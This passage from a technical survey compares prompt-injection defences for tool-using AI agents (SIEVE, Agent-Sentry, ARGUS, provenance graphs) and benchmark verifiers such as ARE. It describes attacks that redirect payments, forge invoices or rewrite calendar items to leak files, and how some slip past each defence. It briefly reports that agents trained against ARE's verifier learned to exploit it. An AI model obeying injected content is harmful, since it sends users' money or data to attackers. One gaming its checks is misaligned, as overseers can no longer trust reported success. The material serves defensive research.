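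On AppWorld, attacks that redirected a call the task already needed succeeded more often than attacks that added one. This is a problem for rules that check the sequence of calls, because a redirected payment occupies the place in the plan where a payment belongs, whereas an added payment shows up as an extra step.

### Using a model only for unclear calls

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SIEVE*, try to settle as many calls as possible without a model's judgement. Before the run, a model builds a graph from the user's request and the tool descriptions. Each node is an expected call, and each arrow marks a call that must come before another. The graph also binds every argument to one of three kinds of source:

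| Binding | What the argument must equal | In the invoice plan |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | A value in the user's request | The vendor's name |
| Field | A named field in an earlier result | The account number in the vendor record |
| Output | Something in an earlier result, not yet identified | The amount in an invoice written as free text |

At each step, the software looks for an unused node that has the proposed tool and whose predecessors have all finished. If exactly one fits and every argument equals its expected value, the outcome is "pass" and the call runs. If no node fits, or a value is wrong, the outcome is "deviation". If several nodes fit, or the software can't work out what a value should be, the call is "unresolved". Deviations and unresolved calls go to a second stage, which computes a score between 0 and 1:

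score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Relevance measures how closely the agent's stated reason resembles the user's request. Necessity is a model's rating of whether the task needs the call. The source term is a fixed rating of where the information came from, and risk is a fixed rating of the tool. The system approves the call if the score is 0.8 or above, blocks it if the score is 0.5 or below, and otherwise asks the user. It adds approved departures to the graph.

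The swapped lookups pass immediately if the graph has no arrow between them. The balance check is a deviation. Suppose the model rates its necessity at 0.7, and relevance and source both score 0.8. SIEVE gives balance lookups a risk of 0.2, so the total is 0.73 and the system asks the user. An unplanned payment has a risk of 1.0. With the same other ratings, it would score 0.65, and the system would also ask the user. Risk counts for so little in the total that SIEVE treats an unexpected lookup almost as strictly as an unexpected payment, whereas DRIFT would let the lookup through.

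On AgentLure, with agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the results were:

| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 33.1% |
| IPIGuard, which follows a graph of calls fixed in advance | 42.5% | 2.81% |
| DRIFT | 82.5% | 6.56% |
| ARGUS | 90.0% | 9.69% |
| SIEVE | 97.5% | 5.94% |

As in the DRIFT experiment, the fixed graph was the safest and least useful. SIEVE completed 39 of the 40 tasks without attacks, and DRIFT completed 33. This difference is real but imprecise, because each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. Their security was nearly identical, with 19 of 320 attacks succeeding against SIEVE and 21 against DRIFT. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V3.1, SIEVE had an attack success rate of 0.34% and a benign utility of 87.63%, compared with 11.99% and 89.69% for no defence.

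The graph saves time and money, but most of the difficult decisions still depend on a model's assessment of what the task needs. When every checked call was sent to the second stage, benign utility stayed the same, but the stage ran 3.60 times per task, compared with 2.05 in the full system. The graph alone therefore settled about 43% of checked calls, and a model helped to decide the rest. In a test on AgentDojo with another model, removing the necessity rating raised attack success from 0.53% to 4.95% and cut utility under attack from 82.51% to 66.49%.

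Under adaptive attacks on AgentLure, SIEVE's attack success rate rose from 5.94% to 7.5%.

### What happens to a call outside the plan

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) works without a plan for each task. It learns what an agent normally does from earlier runs, both harmless and attacked. For each consequential call, a classifier estimates the probability that it is malicious, using features such as which tools came before it and which sources supplied its arguments. The system allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above. For probabilities in between, it checks whether earlier harmless runs used the same recipients, accounts or files, and sends any cases that remain unclear to a model.

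The system lets lookups run without a check but records what they return. Order matters only if the sequence looks suspicious compared with earlier runs. The researchers reworded each training request several times to capture harmless variation, and the agent often made different lookups for the same goal. An alternative version replaces the classifier with patterns found in earlier runs. It allows any call that matches none of those patterns, whereas a plan does not allow calls that don't match it.

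On 5,380 recorded runs, Agent-Sentry let through 96.4% of harmless runs and stopped 96.8% of attacks. It sent only 3.1% of its decisions to the model. Shopping and software repositories were harder because harmless tasks there often use values from content that strangers wrote. Since the researchers replayed recordings, we can't tell whether an agent would have recovered from a mistaken block.

The dual-graph defence in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* compares two graphs, one of what the agent should do and one of what it did. A planner builds the first from the request and the tool list alone, so injected text can't affect it. For each sensitive argument, this graph lists the tools whose results may supply the value; for instance, a flight code must come from the flight search. In the paper's main example, a hotel listing contains a fake flight code and the agent tries to book it.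 The booking is a planned call in the right position, but the system blocks the call because the code doesn't appear in the flight results.

The system enforces order surprisingly loosely. If a planned tool appears at an unexpected point, the system skips the model's judgement of whether the step belongs and only checks the sources. The swapped lookups are therefore accepted. The early receipt would fail if the planner had required its payment number to come from the payment, because no payment result exists yet. But the rule that the ledger comes before the receipt would have no effect, since neither step supplies a value to the other.

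| Defence | Unplanned lookup | Unplanned consequential call | Planned call out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |
| DRIFT | Runs | A model judges it | Runs if it only reads, otherwise a model judges it |
| SIEVE | Scored | Scored | Runs if its predecessors have finished, otherwise scored |
| Agent-Sentry | Runs | Compared with earlier runs | Compared with earlier runs if consequential |
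| Dual-graph defence | A model judges it, but blocked once the plan is complete | The same | Sources checked |

For tasks that depend on what the agent finds, the planner can mark a step after which it will replan based on the result, using only the tools it listed at the start. With GPT-4o, the defence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 40% to 1% and benign utility from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, it reduced attack success from 39% to 2% and utility from 53% to 51%. With GPT-4o-mini, utility on AgentDyn fell further, from 50% to 37%.

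Removing the check on sources raised attack success on AgentDojo from 1% to 18% and improved utility by only 1 point. Many attacks therefore used an acceptable tool with a value from the wrong source. This is the best evidence here that an equivalence rule should cover provenance as well as order. The study that produced METAPI has several of the same authors but did not include this defence, so we don't know how well the defence would work against those attacks.

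### Two payments that look the same

Knowing the source of a value is sometimes not enough to distinguish a legitimate action from an injected one. Liang and colleagues describe a document that contains both the account for a genuine bill and an injected request to pay a fee to another account. The two payments use the same tool, follow the same sequence and take their arguments from the same document.

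In a version of the invoice task with no vendor lookup, an agent could read the invoice and pay the vendor's account in one run, then read the invoice and pay an account from an injected line at the bottom in another. Any rule based only on the tools, their order and the source document has the same information about both runs, so it must either allow both, including the injected payment, or block both, including the legitimate one.

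The ARGUS defence labels individual passages within a document as safe or unsafe to rely on. If unsafe passages support an argument of a consequential call, ARGUS allows the call only if the safe passages alone would justify it. It also checks that the call stays within the user's task. On AgentLure with GPT-4o-mini, ARGUS reduced attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%, but it also reduced benign utility from 92.5% to 87.5%. When Weng and colleagues removed the passage labelling, attack success rose to 25.0%. Adaptive attacks on the full system succeeded 5.9% of the time.

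If an attacker replaces the whole document, there is no safe passage left to compare with. All 19 attacks that succeeded against SIEVE on AgentLure did this. In one, the user asks the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event. The attacker has changed the action item to sharing a budget file with an outsider, and the trace doesn't show the original event. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness for a convincing fake invoice. The full invoice plan is safer because it takes the account number from the vendor record, which a forged invoice doesn't alter.

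It also matters who is entitled to supply a value. Wang and colleagues count something as an attack only if it exceeds the authority of whoever controls the text. A biller may change the amount on its own bill, so an agent that pays the new amount has at worst received bad data. But if an unrelated email leads the agent to pay that same amount, the email's sender has set a value they had no authority to set.

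Even a trusted source can supply the wrong value. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the trusted company directory. In 50 such cases, a check on provenance alone allowed every wrong call. Their system, which also compares each recipient, file or endpoint with what the user authorised, allowed none.

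A check modelled on CaMeL also blocked all 50, but it refused 16 of 50 harmless tasks because it required values to appear word for word in the request. The researchers' system refused none of those because it could look up who "my manager" was. However, it refused 16 of 30 harmless requests in a separate set where the agent had to identify the right endpoint. In the main tests, the system received a correct statement of what the user had authorised. A real enforcement layer would have to work that out, and any mistake would carry through to its decisions.

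### The same action with different authority

If two identical calls can differ in whether they are authorised, a direct test is to hold the call fixed and vary the authority behind it. *Same Action, Different Justification*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, does this with pairs of runs that end in the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and arguments. Only one run in each pair has a valid chain of authority leading back to the user.

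*Same Action, Different Justification* compared five defences on five kinds of pair. Keyword filters told none of the pairs apart, as expected, since the words are the same. Three language models that judged only the final action did well when the user's intent was visible. They scored near zero when the pairs differed in the limits of someone's delegated authority or in whether anyone could verify the chain of instructions. In the latter case, they mostly allowed the unauthorised action.

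A gate was given trusted records of who started the request, what they delegated and which steps left an audit trail. It separated all five kinds of pair, taking a median of 0.1 milliseconds. But the test environment supplied those records and guaranteed that they were accurate. An agent that works across several companies' services may have no such records, and content passed along a valid chain of authority can still be false.

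In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave reviewing systems written evidence of authority. One context might show an active delegation that permits a refund, and another might show that someone has revoked it. Three security experts labelled 200 such contexts. Of the eight systems, two were right on all 160 test cases, while the other six wrongly approved between a handful and 72 of a possible 80 unauthorised actions. The better models can therefore apply evidence of authority when they have it. The final actions in the ICML study didn't contain that evidence, and neither does a list of tool names in the right order.

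### Counting false blocks

None of these defence experiments reports separate false-block rates for swapped steps, added lookups and replaced tools. A task may involve all three, and a benchmark usually records only whether the agent finished. An agent may complete more tasks under one defence than another because the defence is better at accepting harmless reorderings, or just because it gives the agent better guidance on how to continue after a block. To find out, researchers would need to take an approved plan, make one change at a time, and have people label each version as harmless or harmful. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) comes closest in method, since it keeps the task and the proposed action fixed and varies only whether the user has permitted the action, but it doesn't test changes to the sequence.

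Task completion is also a poor substitute for counting refusals. AgentLure records how many attack-free runs contain at least one, so we can compare the two measures. These figures are for GPT-4o-mini, which completed 37 of the 40 tasks without a defence:

| Defence | Runs with a refusal | Fewer tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 3 | 5 |
| ACE, which follows a plan made in advance | 5 | 5 |
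| ToolFilter, which allows only tools chosen from the request | 10 | 11 |
| InjecGuard, which looks for injected text | 8 | 1 |
| ARGUS | 3 | 2 |

InjecGuard interfered with eight runs but lost only one task, so the agent must usually have found another way to finish. DRIFT lost more tasks than it had runs with refusals, so some of the losses must have another cause, perhaps text that the isolator masked. The refusal count isn't an exact count of false blocks, because an agent can propose a bad call without being attacked.

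A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Jing and colleagues tested a small model that had to explain each decision in a set format, and the software blocked the action whenever it couldn't read the answer. In one run, none of the 80 forbidden actions went through, but the model had correctly refused only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 because the answers were unreadable. Only 10 of the 80 permitted actions went through. When the software forced the model's answers into the right format, the model still allowed no forbidden actions, and the number of permitted actions it allowed rose to 71.

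Adding reviewers can also block permitted requests. On 1,215 requests checked against answers from real access-control software, the best model approved one request it should have refused. A second model with veto power caught that mistake but also rejected 171 permitted requests that the first had approved.

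## How well automatic trace comparison agrees with human judgement

People who build agent benchmarks face much the same problem as designers of enforcement layers. Their software usually has to determine whether a run that differs from a reference answer still counts as a success. Several teams have compared their software's verdicts with people's, which gives some direct evidence of how well a program can recognise a harmless difference.

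### How much runs vary without an attacker

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 office tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so all the variation came from the models.

The study measures structural consistency from tool names alone. For each pair of runs, it counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list of names into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Argument consistency is the share of argument values that two runs have in common at each step. Structural consistency averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69, so agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but often gave them different arguments.

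When a model's tool sequences for a task were highly consistent (0.90 or above), 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less consistent. Consistency in the tools' arguments had no significant link with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that argument variation is benign, since much of it is as minor as "Alice" versus "alice".

Part of the link between structure and correctness is built into the scoring. Software judged correctness with a rubric that required certain tools, so a run that skipped one failed automatically. The conclusion about arguments applies only to runs without an attacker, because a run in which an attacker redirects a payment has the correct tool sequence but one wrong argument.

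The study recommends comparing only the first two calls of each run with a reference, because 60% of first differences appeared there. But even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so the first two made up most of a typical run. In the invoice plan, the first two calls are lookups, and this monitor would stop checking just before the payment.

Vague requests made agents less predictable. Argument consistency was 0.52 on tasks such as "Get me ready for the investor call" and 0.72 on clearly specified tasks, while structural consistency was 0.79 and 0.89 respectively. Agents will therefore depart from the plan more often when the user's request is vague, which is also when an enforcement layer has the least information for judging those departures.

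### Changing the plan

*From Plan to Action* covers 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers also tried removing the whole plan, removing reproduction or validation, adding runs of existing tests, adding a final summary, moving the patch before reproduction, and repeating the plan every five steps.

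They score compliance as the cube root of the product of three numbers:

- coverage, the share of planned phases that the agent carried out;
- order, the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases;
- fidelity, the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were either planned or carried out.

For two of the models, successful runs followed the standard plan significantly more closely than failed ones. The other two showed no significant link, and for GPT-5 mini the trend was reversed. It tended to skip reproducing the bug when the bug was easy and to follow the plan on hard bugs, which it solved less often.

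Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models, but an incomplete plan could lower it more. Adding relevant phases could also lower it, especially early in a run. However, each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, and 4 to 16 of these bugs per model remained after the researchers repeated runs to filter out chance. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug, and the model then kept patching the code to pass that test.

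The paper concludes that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial". This is good evidence against exact matching for coding agents, but weaker evidence against it for agents that pay invoices, because skipping a phase in a coding benchmark results in a bad patch at worst.

Both studies turn a comparison into a score, and it is tempting to set a threshold and block any run that falls below it. Here are the scores for the four invoice runs, with each step of the plan treated as a phase:

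| Run | Tool-sequence similarity | Plan compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped lookups | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Added balance check | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Chat instead of email | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Early receipt | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Each measure gives the swapped lookups and the early receipt the same score, because neither formula accounts for which steps depend on which. No threshold can therefore accept the harmless swap and reject the harmful early receipt.

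### Six ways to compare a run with a reference

Most benchmarks use one of these rules, or a mixture:

- Exact match: the run has the same calls in the same order.
- In-order match: the reference calls all occur in the reference order, with anything in between.
- Unordered set: the run has the same calls, each the same number of times, in any order.
- Dependency graph: the run has the same calls, and each comes after the calls it depends on.
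- Final state: the stored data and sent messages at the end match the reference.
- Model judge: a language model reads the run and decides whether it succeeded.

Suppose the approved invoice plan is the reference and the first four rules compare only tool names. The last column adds a fifth run, in which the agent pays the vendor and then immediately pays a stranger.

| Rule | Swapped lookups | Balance check | Chat message | Early receipt | Extra payment |
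|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| In-order match | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Unordered set | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Dependency graph | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Final state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass if it ignores the receipt's wording | Fail |

The table has no row for a model judge because its verdict depends on the model, the instructions and sometimes chance. The dependency graph is clearly wrong only on the balance check, and a designer can fix that by ignoring lookups.

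*Introducing Plan Validation in Copilot Studio Kit* (Leibowitz, 2025) describes a Microsoft test in which a developer writes a sample request, lists the tools the agent should use, and sets how much deviation from the list to allow. Software calculates the deviation without a model judge. In one example, a user asks for parks in Colorado with activities and a place to camp. One run calls tools for parks, activities and campgrounds. Another skips the campground tool and fills in the camping details from what the model learned in training. Both answers look fine, but the second could send the user to a campground that has closed.

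This is a sensible way to catch skipped tools before release, but it would be a crude rule for blocking calls because a tolerance treats all tools alike. If the invoice test allowed one missing tool out of five, it would pass a run missing either the vendor lookup or the receipt.

A comparison can also allow small differences in arguments. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) converts each call to text, uses a small language model to turn the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares these lists to measure how similar two calls are. It then pairs the agent's calls with reference calls to the same tool so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and leaves poor matches unpaired. It scores order separately. A reworded search query can therefore still get credit, and anyone can inspect the pairs afterwards. But two account numbers that differ in one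 digit may get almost the same list of numbers, so this method would be a poor way to check a payment.

In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train agents with a reward that combines several rules. They point out that a valid run may differ from the reference, for example by requesting a different maximum number of search results. Their reward is therefore a weighted average of how well the calls match a reference and whether the final state matches, minus a penalty for long runs. Equal weights gave the best peak accuracy, and using either part alone gave worse results. This suggests that each comparison catches something the other misses, but the experiment measured how well agents learned, not whether people agreed with the scores.

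### How the ARE verifier works

The most thoroughly described comparison of this kind is in *ARE* (2025), from Meta. ARE is a platform for running agents in simulated environments, and its main benchmark is Gaia2, which has 1,120 scenarios on an imitation smartphone with apps for email, chat, shopping and so on. For each scenario, a person writes down the smallest set of consequential calls that would complete the task, and which of them depend on which. The verifier then checks a run as follows:

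1. Ignore every lookup.
2. Count how many times the agent used each consequential tool. If the counts differ from the reference, fail the run.
3. Sort the reference calls so that each comes after the calls it depends on.
4. Take each reference call in turn and look for an unused call by the agent to the same tool with equivalent arguments. Identifiers must match exactly. A language model compares flexible text, such as the body of an email.
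5. Check that the reference call's predecessors, which the paper calls its parents, already match earlier calls by the agent.
6. If the scenario specifies a delay, check that the agent waited about the right length of time.
7. Pass the run if every reference call has a match.

The platform ignores lookups because many different searches can lead to the same correct action, so agents can look things up as often as they like without penalty. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as focused on goals instead of the best path.

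In the invoice example, the verifier would accept the swapped lookups and the balance check. It would also accept the ledger update and the receipt in either order, unless whoever wrote the reference made one depend on the other. It would reject the early receipt at step 5, because no payment comes before it.

The designers considered comparing only final states, as some other benchmarks do. They chose to check each consequential call because an agent can make a mistake and still reach the correct final state. Suppose an agent creates a calendar event with the wrong address and then corrects it. The calendar ends up the same as if the agent had got it right the first time, but anyone invited may have seen the wrong address.

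### 450 runs labelled by people

The designers tested the verifier on 450 Gaia2 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. For comparison, they gave a language model all the agent's actions and the same criteria and asked it to decide by itself. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
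| Model judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of runs the method passed that people also passed, so low precision means many false passes. Recall is the share of runs people passed that the method also passed, so low recall means many false failures.

These figures imply that people passed about 140 of the 450 runs. The model judge wrongly passed about 100 of the roughly 310 bad runs, while the ARE verifier wrongly passed one or two. The judge also wrongly failed about 24 good runs, and the verifier about 7. The verifier made fewer errors of both kinds, so it wasn't just stricter. It did better because it broke the decision into small steps and used a model only to compare pieces of text.

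A stronger model might judge better than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024. The gap is still striking because the judge had the same criteria.

For the labels, people recorded the verdict the verifier was supposed to reach, so the 0.98 mainly shows that the software applies its rules correctly. It is much weaker evidence that the rules match what a user would accept.

### When two different calls do the same job

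The verifier treats no two consequential calls as equivalent. If the reference sends a message through the Messages app and the agent sends the same message through the Chats app, the run fails. The invoice run that replaces the email with a chat message would fail for the same reason.

This assumption is reasonable in Gaia2 because the scenario writers tried to state the user's preferences clearly enough that only one set of consequential calls would satisfy them. Real requests often leave the choice open, and substitution contracts would be one way to handle such requests. All 450 runs came from scenarios written to satisfy the assumption, so they can't show how often it causes problems.

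A run can also fail because it makes a different number of calls from the reference. If the reference sends two separate emails and the agent sends one email to both recipients, the run fails at step 2. Some users wouldn't care, while others would be annoyed that each recipient could see the other's address.

### An audit of four benchmarks

The ARE figures come from the verifier's own designers, whereas *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) audited other people's software. Three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks, spending an average of about 11 minutes on each, and settled any disagreements among themselves. They found the official verdict wrong in 92 runs (18.5%).

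| Benchmark | How it scores runs | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database state and required statements | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A model checks the claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the run | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Each benchmark was tested with only one agent, and a different agent might trigger different errors, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of the benchmarks. But it shows that both fixed rules and model judges can often be wrong.

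On τ²-Bench Retail, eight of the 11 errors were false negatives (good runs that failed) and three were false positives (bad runs that passed). In one false negative, a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answers $708. The benchmark fails the run because it looks for the text "1628", a total that includes reservations the user asked to cancel. The agent's tool calls and the final database were both right. (The paper lists this case under Retail even though it concerns flights, so its breakdown by domain may contain mistakes.)

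In one false positive, a user asks to return two orders, and the agent hands the conversation to a human without making either return. The benchmark passes the agent because the reference also leaves the database unchanged. A final-state comparison can't distinguish an agent that investigated and rightly decided not to act from one that never tried.

Many of the errors on BFCL came from comparing too much. The software could fail a run over punctuation or a field unrelated to the request. It could also stop at a mistake that the agent would have corrected a moment later. An enforcement layer that compared whole records would produce false blocks for the same reasons.

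The audit also includes 23 complete reruns of LiveMCPBench with the same agent and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% (55 to 73 of the 95 tasks), with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If each task passed independently with a probability of 69%, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points.

The judge accounts for only part of this variation, because the agent also acted differently each time. The scoring adds randomness because, for every task, a model first writes a new list of criteria, and a model then grades the run against that list in a second request. The same run could pass under one list and fail under another. To measure the judge's share of the variation, researchers would have to score the same recorded runs repeatedly.

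### Using code before a model

Vaghasiya and colleagues also built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, that tries to avoid these problems. Code first checks facts about the final state, such as whether a file exists or a calendar has the right event. If a required check fails, the run fails. A model then judges qualities that code can't easily measure, such as whether the agent explained itself adequately, but it can't overrule a failed check. An agent that makes a faulty call can read the error and try again, and the benchmark records these repairs separately.

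Six models each attempted 70 tasks, and experts reviewed all 420 runs. The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of them (95.5%). The other 19 were all runs that the benchmark failed and the experts accepted.

Finding no false passes is encouraging, but the experts rejected only 55 runs, and 29 of those came from a single small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Even if the 55 runs were independent, a true false-pass rate of 5% could still produce none. The researchers also wrote the tasks, so the result can't be compared directly with their audit of other people's benchmarks.

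Checking the final state can also miss an agent that did the right thing without good reason. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. The agent reads one charge, sees the expected amount, and refunds a different charge for the same amount. The refund may be correct, but the agent never checked the charge it refunded.

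Their benchmark, SafeActBench, therefore lists the facts that an agent must establish before each consequential call. Without using a model judge, software checks whether earlier results established those facts about the right record, whether the call's arguments are correct, and whether the calls it depends on came first. In the invoice example, an agent that skipped the vendor lookup and paid the account printed on a genuine invoice would pass the ARE verifier, which ignores lookups, because the payment is correct. The same agent would fail SafeActBench if the specification required the account to come from the vendor record.

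The researchers then changed recorded runs in ways that should or shouldn't matter:

| Change to the run | Variants accepted |
|---|---|
| An extra lookup | 395 of 395 |
| Two independent consequential calls swapped | 132 of 132 |
| The same fact from a different tool | 89 of 89 |
| The same fact by another search route | 32 of 32 |
| Evidence about the wrong record | 0 of 20 |
| Out-of-date evidence | 0 of 30 |

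The researchers tested each change separately, so this is close to the experiment that the studies of defences lack. The results are perfect partly because the researchers repaired the software during testing. In the first round, an error in handling dates made it wrongly reject four runs. The table also has no row for replacing one consequential call with another, such as sending a chat message instead of an email.

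Reviewers also checked 300 actions from ordinary runs, of which the software had classified 150 as supported by evidence and 150 as unsupported. They disagreed with three classifications in the first group and two in the second. These error rates are low, even though judging whether evidence supports an action is harder than judging whether the task was completed.

Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In a separate check of 120 cases, two annotators agreed 95.8% of the time on whether the evidence supported the action, but only 86.7% of the time on whether it established a particular required fact. A third person settled the differences. Software that matches the settled answer 98% of the time may therefore disagree with an individual reviewer much more than 2% of the time.

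### What carries over to enforcement

A designer of an enforcement layer can reuse much of what these verifiers do. Comparing consequential calls separately from lookups, matching identifiers exactly and allowing some freedom in prose all work during a run too. The check on predecessors also works then, because it needs only the calls made so far. The designer could also use the tests with altered runs to check a new enforcement layer before anyone relied on it.

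A benchmark scores a run after it has finished, so the ARE verifier can count all the payments and fail a run that has one too many. An enforcement layer has to stop the extra payment before it happens. Its mistakes are also more serious, because a wrong verdict on a live payment can send the money to a stranger rather than slightly change a score.

Having a reference answer is an even bigger advantage. In a benchmark version of the invoice task, the person who wrote the reference would know the vendor's real account number, so the verifier could compare it with the one the agent used. In real use, the layer has to judge the number by where it came from, and the 0.98 agreement doesn't measure how well it would do that. SafeActBench is closer to real use because it checks where evidence came from, but people still wrote the required facts and the correct arguments for every case.

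Ignoring lookups is also safer in a benchmark than in real use, where a query can leak private data.

None of these comparisons with human judgement was designed to test prompt injection. An error rate measured on ordinary runs can be far too optimistic when someone is looking for errors to exploit. When ARE's verifier was used to train agents, some learned to exploit it, and ARE's designers had to add a check that the agents' messages made sense overall. This was a mild case, because the agents were only being rewarded for passing, whereas an attacker can study the rule and write the injected text to fit it.
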